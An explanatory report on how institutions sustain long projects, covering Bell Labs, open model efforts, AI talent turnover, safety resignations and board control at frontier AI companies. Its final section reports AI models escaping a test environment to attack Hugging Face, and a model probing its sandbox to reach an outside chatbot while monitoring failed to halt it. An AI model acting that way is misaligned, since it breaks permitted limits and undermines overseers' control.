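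Torvalds recently signed a new contract with the Linux Foundation and doesn't intend to leave soon. His authority to refuse work from powerful companies may be harder to pass on than the rest of his job, since it rests on his record and not on any rule. If a successor lacked that authority, companies could maintain their own versions of the kernel, because the licence lets anyone copy it. They would then have to keep merging thousands of changes a month from the main version, which gives them a strong reason not to split off.

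### Research on the telephone bill

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, set up Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published the mathematical theory of information there a year later. Bell Labs also produced Unix, the operating system on which Torvalds modelled Linux. The laboratory employed about 25,000 people at its peak. Most of them developed equipment for the telephone network rather than doing basic research.

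Regulation made this research unusually easy to fund. Government regulators set telephone prices so that AT&T's companies could recover their costs and earn a reasonable return on what they had invested:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + allowed rate of return × capital

AT&T could support research for years without showing that each project would pay, because it could recover the cost through telephone bills. If it spent another $50 million on research and regulators accepted this as an operating cost, its allowed revenue would also rise by $50 million and its profit would stay the same. Customers' bills would rise slightly, and few customers could switch to another telephone company. In practice, regulators could object and prices took time to adjust. The local telephone companies helped to pay for research by giving AT&T a small percentage of their revenue, and Western Electric, AT&T's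 manufacturing company, paid for much of the work on particular products.

AT&T's managers decided what Bell Labs did and had a clear use for its results. Mervin Kelly, who led the laboratory in the 1950s, described three kinds of work. Researchers looked for new knowledge, systems engineers judged what the telephone network could use, and development engineers designed equipment for Western Electric to make. The process could be slow. AT&T opened its first large electronic exchange in 1965, eighteen years after the transistor was invented.

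The laboratory replaced staff who left by recruiting steadily from the best university departments and offering long careers. It faced less competition for recruits than AI companies do, partly because few other employers let physicists choose their own problems at an industrial salary.

The monopoly also restricted how the research was used. AT&T long stopped customers from attaching other firms' equipment to its network, until regulators ruled against it in 1968. An antitrust settlement in 1956 barred it from most businesses outside telephones and made it license its existing patents without charge. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that the free licensing raised the number of later inventions building on those patents by 17% in the first five years. The gain came outside telephone equipment, a market Bell still dominated.

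### After the break-up

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which on 1 January 1984 became seven independent regional firms with a shared research laboratory. AT&T kept Bell Labs, Western Electric and the long-distance business, where it now faced competitors. Its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about half in 1996.

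In 1989 regulators replaced the return-based rule for AT&T's long-distance prices with a price cap, which let the company keep whatever it saved by cutting costs. Spending another $50 million on research then reduced profit unless the research led to something AT&T could sell or use. Bell Labs' managers moved research closer to the company's businesses, and much of the work with no obvious customer shrank over the following years.

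AT&T spun off its equipment business in 1996 as Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs. Lucent lost a large part of its sales when the telecommunications boom collapsed after 2000, and it cut tens of thousands of jobs. The French company Alcatel bought Lucent in 2006. In 2008 the merged firm withdrew from basic physics, where Bell Labs researchers had won several Nobel prizes. Nokia has owned Bell Labs since 2016, and the laboratory still does research on communications.

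The break-up of AT&T doesn't fully explain the decline of Bell Labs. Long-distance profits kept the lab going for more than a decade afterwards, and the telecommunications crash and bad decisions at Lucent caused much of the later damage. IBM, which wasn't broken up, also cut its research in the early 1990s when its computer business got into trouble. In both cases, the company funding the research could no longer count on its income. Frontier AI companies are closer to Lucent than to the old AT&T in this respect, because no regulator lets them add the cost of failed research to customers' bills.

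### Can volunteers build language models?

Some projects have tried to build AI models in the open, as Linux developers build the kernel or physicists build detectors. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language models. The projects included volunteer groups, research institutes, start-ups and large technology companies. Some were run by a company and others by loose communities, though most had at least some formal organisation. One or two interviews per project are enough to describe these arrangements but not to judge which works best.

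A few selected people typically handled the early stages of developing an open model, and outsiders joined in larger numbers after its release, when they could adapt it to another language or test it for faults. Most open models are therefore open only once they are finished, when anyone with modest hardware can modify them.

The most ambitious exception was BLOOM, a model that the BigScience workshop released in 2022. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, coordinated more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations. The contributors chose and prepared the training data, and designed and tested the model. The French government subsidised their use of Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris.

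BigScience's training run took about 118 days on 384 chips, or 1.1 million chip-hours. Meta's 54 days of training for Llama 3 used almost 21 million chip-hours on 16,000 faster chips. BigScience's main work lasted only about a year, so it never had to replace its staff or win further grants large enough to keep up with companies.

Other open projects have also relied on someone else's computers. EleutherAI, which volunteers started on a chat server in 2020, trained one of its largest models on chips provided by the cloud company CoreWeave. It trained a later set of models, Pythia, with help from the start-up Stability AI, which soon ran into financial trouble. Marin, a newer project begun at Stanford University, publishes its experiments as they happen and invites outsiders to propose their own, but it trains on chips that Google provides to researchers. Any of these sponsors could withdraw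 much faster than a government could leave CERN.

In principle a group of governments could share the cost of compute through a treaty, as proposals for a "CERN for AI" suggest. The payments would have to be far larger than BigScience's grant and continue for as long as the project did, because a model falls behind within a year or two, while a particle detector can stay useful for decades. Members would also have to agree on whether to publish the model. CERN's members can share a measurement of the Higgs boson without giving away a commercial or military advantage, but they would be much less able to do so with a highly capable AI model.

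Linux contributors share costs in a different way, but it suits an AI model less well. A chip maker that pays someone to write a kernel driver gets a driver for its own product, whereas a company that pays for part of a training run doesn't get a separate part of the model. Developers also tend to gather around each new model and then leave for the next one, according to research on Hugging Face that Linåker and colleagues cite. In that research, developers mostly used the models and asked for help or documentation, and seldom worked together to improve them. Linåker and colleagues also cite a study in which 1% of the models accounted for 99% of the downloads.

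The software used to build models has fared better, because many companies need the same tools and can improve them piece by piece. Meta created PyTorch, which researchers use to write and train neural networks, and in 2022 handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. Engineers from competing companies now contribute to PyTorch and can keep using and improving it even if Meta stops funding it.

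## Why is it hard for AI companies to hire and keep specialists?

Few employers competed with Bell Labs for its physicists, but an experienced AI researcher in 2026 can move between about ten large companies and dozens of start-ups, and investors may fund the researcher to start a new company.

### Experience that few people have

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks the movement of technical staff. Using public information from August 2026, Zeki found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. It left out managers, interns and sales staff, and probably missed people who don't list their jobs publicly. Only a fairly small group of the 20,900 know how to train a frontier model.

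That group grows slowly because people learn the work mainly by doing it. Universities can teach the mathematics of neural networks, but they can't give a class 16,000 chips for two months. Even a large company does few runs of that size, so few people see one go wrong. SDC could train novices to program for SAGE in 16 weeks because the trainees could practise on small programs. China now has fewer places to learn. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites a recruiter who thinks only about a dozen companies there can still afford to spend heavily on pre-training.

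Much of what these people know is also unwritten. Papers usually describe the method that worked and leave out the ones that failed, though knowing what to skip can save months of compute. Companies have also begun to publish less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had started holding back some commercially sensitive papers for six months. Rivals that can't read about a technique have more reason to hire someone who has used it.

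### What rivals will pay

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. At that scale, a researcher whose judgement saved 2% of the compute would be worth $100 million a year. This helps to explain why Meta, which was building a new AI laboratory, made a few offers of that order in the summer of 2025. The New York Times reported that one of them, to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, was for about $250 million over four years.

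Ordinary offers are much lower but still high. Anthropic advertises base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers (The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*). Trading firms compete for the same people and typically pay new PhDs in machine learning $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year (The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*). In China, the top packages reach 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million).

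Shares can be worth far more than salaries. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports from the company's filing that holders of its stock options had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September. About $73 billion of that had *vested*, meaning the holders had worked long enough to keep it. The other $46 billion depended on people staying. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* reports that Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, told CNN that Anthropic had lost very few people because employees knew how much money they would lose by leaving.

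This hold on staff weakens as shares vest and people can sell them. Anthropic let employees sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and will let them sell up to another 35% after it publishes its annual results. Someone with $20 million in the bank can afford to leave for a more interesting job or stop working.

### Contracts and visas

In many places, employers can use a *non-compete agreement* to stop staff who leave from joining a competitor for some months. California refuses to enforce nearly all such agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so their researchers can usually move to a competitor immediately.

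Britain and China allow non-compete agreements. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind used them to keep some British staff away from rivals for up to a year, on full pay. Chinese law permits up to two years if the employer pays compensation. Even so, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main models, in the year to November 2026, and about 30 of them joined Tencent.

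Non-competes seem to reduce movement between employers. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed employers less often, and that the effect was strongest for those in narrow technical fields. Frontier AI researchers fit that description, so California's refusal to enforce most non-competes probably makes these researchers harder to keep.

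A Californian company can still sue over stolen trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused a former engineer of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. But an employer can't claim a person's general skill and experience as its trade secrets, and these are hard to separate from secrets that nobody wrote down.

Immigration rules also limit hiring. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China, and 37% had first degrees from the United States. Many foreign specialists need an H-1B visa, and the United States issues only 85,000 new ones a year under its main quota. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on most new applications for workers outside the country, initially for a year. OpenAI can afford the fee more easily than a university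 or a small company.

Some researchers have left for Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, took over ByteDance's Seed in February 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent that December (VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì*). Chinese companies may also struggle to keep them. Another senior researcher, whom Tencent hired in February 2026, reportedly left less than nine months later.

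### How many people leave?

No frontier AI company regularly publishes its turnover, so outsiders estimate it from online profiles. The most quoted figures come from the venture-capital firm SignalFire (2025). According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire counted the people each company had hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. If people leave at a steady rate and a share *r* remains after two years, the yearly loss is 1 − √*r*. The table also gives Zeki's count of how many people each company hired for every one who left.

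| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year | Hires per leaver, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 |

Meta and OpenAI lose staff at close to the 20% a year that SDC lost in 1958. But these estimates cover people who joined before the 2025 bidding for specialists, so the estimates may not describe the present market.

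Hires per leaver can mislead, because the ratio rises when a company grows, even if its staff are no more likely to stay. If a company hires *k* people for each one who leaves, its net growth is (*k* − 1) times the number of leavers. Zeki put the average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. Dividing these by *k* − 1, which is 21 for Anthropic and 4.7 for OpenAI, gives yearly losses of about 7% and 21% of the staff each had at the start of the year. This estimate is rough because it mixes a 2025 ratio with a longer average, but it puts the two companies in the same order as SignalFire did.

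When a company grows quickly, the experienced minority has to train everyone else while doing its own work, as Brooks pointed out. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. Even if nobody had left, 82% of its staff would have been there for less than 21 months.

### Leaving to start a company

Senior researchers can quickly raise enough money to compete with their former employers. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within four months of its founding in June 2024, and its reported total has since reached $8 billion. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research companies founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, an average of about $800 million each, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

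Investors are mainly paying for the founders' experience. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March 2026 and set up a company two months later. The Chinese journalist 万 (2026) reports in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* that the company raised several hundred million dollars at a valuation of $2 billion before it had a product, revenue or a public name. Anthropic reached a value of about $1.5 trillion less than six years after its founding, so investors can accept many failures in the hope of backing a similar success.

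Google has lost some of its best-known people to start-ups and rivals. In 2024 it agreed to pay about $2.7 billion to license technology from Noam Shazeer's start-up and bring him back. Shazeer helped to lead Google's Gemini models but stayed for less than two years, leaving for OpenAI in June 2026. Within a day, John Jumper also left Google for Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

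In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Google tried to keep them, according to 万. When that failed, its parent company, Alphabet, helped fund the start-up (The Week's *Google* (2026)).

By then, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper had also left DeepMind. That is about 11% a year over five years, no worse than the company's usual rate by SignalFire's figures. Google's recent losses are unusual because the people who left were so senior and left so close together.

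New companies also have trouble keeping specialists. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025, but its co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that October. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with the researcher Sam Schoenholz (Storyboard18's *Mira Murati's thinking machines loses co-founders as senior leaders return to OpenAI* (2026)).

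xAI had the most complete turnover. Musk founded it with 11 others in 2023, and six of them had left by February 2026, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026). The last, Ross Nordeen, left in March. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk's xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) attributes the later exits mainly to restructuring after xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Others had more personal reasons for leaving. Greg Yang, a co-founder, left because of Lyme disease. Vahid Kazemi, an engineer who was not a founder, complained of 12-hour days and found it boring that all the laboratories were building the same thing.

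### Mission and trust

Researchers who could earn a fortune at several companies can choose an employer for reasons other than pay. Many scientists joined DeepMind to do open-ended research and publish it, but former staff told Nolan that Google expected them to build products after ChatGPT appeared. Bill Peebles, who led research on OpenAI's video model Sora, left in April 2026, a month after the company decided to close the Sora app for lack of compute (The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*). A company that moves chips from one project to another may also lose the people on the first project.

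Anthropic chooses its staff partly by their motives. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to match Meta's largest offers in 2025, and said the next year that the company turned down talented people who did not fit its culture. Interviewers reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. It is hard to tell how much this helps, because employees who believed in the mission also owned shares that rose enormously. The New York Times calculated that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now hold about $66 million on average once it vested (Weinberg, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*).

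DeepSeek relies on a relaxed working culture as well as stock options to keep its researchers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, sets no performance targets, discourages overtime and gives researchers about half of each day for their own ideas. Liang has called keeping the team stable the company's biggest risk. Rivals still hired several of its main researchers, and DeepSeek's V4 report lists nearly 300 authors and marks 10 of them as having left. That is a small share, but 万 notes that the losses affected all four of the company's main lines of research.

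### Resigning over safety

Some people leave because they think their employer is endangering the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. Coxon had spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. In an Axios interview, covered in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon reported seeing no compromise on safety at Anthropic but feared that competition would force one. Coxon wanted companies to coordinate and perhaps pause improvements in their models' abilities.

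Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, and Jacob Coxon quit before then, so he gave up all of them. This makes his warning more credible than one from someone whose shares would rise with talk of powerful AI, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

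By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio objects to companies using models they can't trust to design the next ones, and has set up a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI intended to predict what is true without pursuing goals of its own. Critics mentioned in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* reply that frontier AI is moving so fast, and costs so much to match, that his alternative may arrive too late. If they are right, the people best placed to make AI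 safer may be those working on frontier models.

The disagreement depends partly on who would replace the person who leaves. If a company can quickly hire someone 90% as good, a pre-training researcher who resigns removes only a tenth of one person's contribution. The scarcer the skill, the more the resignation of someone like Coxon slows the company. The same reasoning applies to safety staff, so the company may become less cautious when someone like Robinson leaves. The case for leaving is therefore stronger for people who make models more capable than for people who test or restrain them.

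Resignations can also change who is left to object. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a failing organisation can either leave or complain, and that when leaving is easy, those who care most may go first. Staff who stay can still raise concerns publicly. In July 2026, for example, some early Anthropic employees signed a petition asking the American government to lead an effort to pace AI development. Nicholas Joseph, who was responsible for training Anthropic's models, wrote in the petition that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous.

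Speaking up while still employed has risks. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, alleging it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). Wealth may also make people more willing to believe they do more good by staying.

Leaving can also have unintended effects. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 after disagreements that included safety, and their company became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. A researcher who moves to another frontier company may improve its conduct but also speeds up its work. Resigning to work for a regulator, a university or a group that tests models avoids that problem but means losing access to the newest systems.

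### Do companies slow down when people leave?

People who change jobs take ideas with them. By 2023 all eight inventors of the transformer had left Google, and several had founded companies that used it. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI hired 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. This movement makes it hard for one company to keep a long lead, which helps customers and probably speeds up the whole field. It also makes it hard to keep a dangerous technique within one company.

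Staff have some power over their employers because they can leave, but they don't always use it to push for caution. In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft as they demanded the return of the chief executive the board had dismissed.

xAI is the clearest case of a company in trouble after losing its leaders. In August 2026 Musk told staff that it had "fallen behind", according to a report cited in *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026), and SpaceX paid $60 billion for the coding company Cursor to help it catch up. In November xAI laid off about 60 people from its image and video team (The Information, *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*). But Musk had blamed the company's original structure for its problems, so the leaders' departures may have been as much a result of those problems as a cause.

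Larger companies have coped better with departures. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years after Anthropic's founders left, and it kept growing after Sutskever and Murati left in 2024. 万 reports that Axios linked a delay to Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro partly to low morale and departures, but Google released a new generation of Gemini models that autumn. Dean and Shazeer helped build much of what those models depend on, so their absence may matter more for models Google has not yet designed.

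## Who can overrule the leaders of an AI company?

In most companies, shareholders elect a board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried that shareholders would push them to take risks with powerful AI, so each company gave some control to people who did not stand to profit from it. OpenAI's directors used that control to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but he returned to the job five days later.

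### What a board is up against

Directors know less about an AI company's models than the people who build them, and they get most of their information from the managers they supervise. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

Directors also need investors to keep paying for compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent much more on compute in 2024 than it earned in revenue, which was reportedly under $4 billion. Investors can oppose a board's decision without a vote by declining to put in more money.

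Staff may be the hardest group to overrule. An engineer who resigns alone in protest gives up pay and shares while the company carries on. If nearly everyone resigns together and another company hires them all, each person loses much less, and the board no longer has the staff to run the company.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that investors could buy into, with a cap on their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, whose managers had a legal duty to put safety before profit, as Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026).

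On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave little further explanation. Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire Altman and then anyone else who wanted to leave, at matching pay. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff all pressed for his return. Many of the staff owned valuable equity in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion.

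More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Sam Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever signed it, although he had voted for the dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board.

Press reports said the dispute was partly about safety, but a law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him either way, but they could not make the staff work for anyone else. They also said so little that employees had no reason to take their side.

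*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares OpenAI's directors with those of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors override it to protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights. It later spun off its whole ice cream business.

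Fried told Fortune that OpenAI's directors had likewise achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while they and many safety researchers left (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have given such guardians power over investors. The third is Anthropic, so the pattern is based on two cases. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been if the directors had done nothing. Still, the cases show that a guardian's legal power can fail the first time anyone uses it against the people who supply the money or the work.

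### The structure OpenAI has now

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have weakened the nonprofit's control. Critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The company would still remove the cap on returns, and Altman told employees that it was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" (The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*). Some former employees filed a brief in a lawsuit against OpenAI, urging the judge to take the limits of its original nonprofit form seriously.

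OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. Its business is now a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owned about a quarter of the business at the time and appoints all its directors. The Foundation's four-person Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. In agreements with the two attorneys general, OpenAI promised to put safety decisions before financial ones. Fried expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to modify those agreements if the structure gets in the way of selling shares to the public.

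The Foundation is a weak check on the company because nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be overruling themselves. The main exception is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that he can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see the information the board receives about safety decisions. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has ever intervened or, if it hasn't, whether it saw no need to or was afraid to.

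Managers make the routine decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those choices. In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

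Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. Former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them, but the jury was not asked to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss him.

### Two locks at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, chose a different design. In 2023 they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The Trust chose one of the five directors in 2023 and now elects, and can remove, a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's did.

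The Trust can't dismiss any employee, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to replace enough directors, who could then vote to dismiss him. This extra step makes a sudden crisis less likely, but an objecting trustee would first have to find directors willing to act.

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it expected the trustees to agree most changes to it with the board or the shareholders. It also let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders alter the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fried called this a kill switch and thought it made the arrangement workable, because trustees who can lose their power will be careful about using it. It also means that investors could remove the trustees in the kind of dispute the Trust exists for.

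Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public added a second block of power. Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders, holds one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Ordinary shareholders have the other 49.9%. Amodei owns about 2% of the company (The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*). The other founders each hold almost as many shares, so without the special share the seven would have about 14% of the votes.

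The founders direct that share by majority vote, with one vote each, according to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*. Four people acting together can therefore outvote every other shareholder. Founder LLC loses its power after 90 days with fewer than three founders in it, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). If exactly three remained, two of them could direct the share.

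After the founders' share lapses, the board will split into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). Replacing the directors whom shareholders elect would then take several years. The Trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it.

The founders' votes may also have changed who can alter the Trust and remove its trustees. If their special share counts in a vote to alter the Trust, investors can no longer form the large majority needed to remove the trustees without the founders. The founders could then protect the Trust from investors, or refuse to protect it if the trustees turned against them. Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on changes that would damage its special rights, which makes it hard to take the founders' power away without their consent.

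Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The Trust and the founders have not yet disagreed in public. The arrangement looks stable partly because the founders are still united, and it may not be tested until they fall out or retire.

### How DeepMind lost its independence

Google DeepMind has no outside body with a legal right to overrule its parent company. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, asked for an ethics board as part of the company's sale to Google in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had then spent years seeking a separate legal structure like those of nonprofit groups, and that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Hassabis led the combined unit, but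 its main job was now to build models for Google's products.

By 2026 those models were behind their rivals. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told hundreds of staff in April to move faster, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). Google then delayed its new flagship model by two months because it trailed in areas such as coding. On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis would become chair, with fewer management duties, and that his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, would run the unit. Staff learned the next day that some teams were moving from DeepMind into Google itself.

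DeepMind's leaders had no way to refuse the reorganisation, though it may have been good management, since Google was losing senior researchers and falling behind. Brin and Larry Page hold a little over half of the votes in Google's parent company, Alphabet, so together they can settle any dispute about the laboratory, even though neither of them runs it.

| Who has the power | What they can do | How it could end or change |
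|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint every director; halt releases through its safety committee | OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreements |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove most directors | No end date; the 2023 terms let the trustees agree changes with the company, or a large majority of shareholders impose them |
| Anthropic's Founder LLC | Cast 50.1% of votes on most other matters | Ends when fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
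| Alphabet | Reorganise Google DeepMind or replace its head | No outside limit |

### When OpenAI stopped itself

None of these bodies is publicly known to have ordered a company to stop training a model. OpenAI's managers did so twice in 2026. In July, models OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Early evidence also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability, at which OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development and not only before release.

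On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. The pause allowed staff to isolate the research computers better and monitor more of what the models did. Monitored work needed about 20% more compute. OpenAI also told staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a serious alert.

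On 20 September, OpenAI asked a model in training to find obscure information without internet access. When its searches failed, the model began probing the restrictions and found a way to reach an outside chatbot. It tested the connection with a question about France, then sent 18 more requests for help with its task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The monitoring system raised an alert and a person acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically, as staff had expected it to. OpenAI later described "confusion around whether it should have been stopped" (NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*). Someone shut it down by hand two and a half hours later, five times the limit set in August.

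OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days. It had relied on a *safety case*, a written argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, which was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the internet. Engineers closed the gap and built a system called Control Room, which every research job must check before it generates output. Control Room cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, even if the job's own software does not carry out the stop.

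OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) presents these pauses as part of a deliberate policy of pacing its work. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI accepted that these requirements slow releases. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done poorly in tests of whether it behaved as intended. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

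These pauses show that managers of a frontier company can stop expensive work when they are frightened enough. The evidence supports little beyond that, because both pauses followed an incident and ended when the same managers decided they had fixed the problem. Both also lasted two weeks or less, except for the largest run, which was paused for longer. A harder test would be a year-long pause with no incident to justify it and a rival about to overtake the company.

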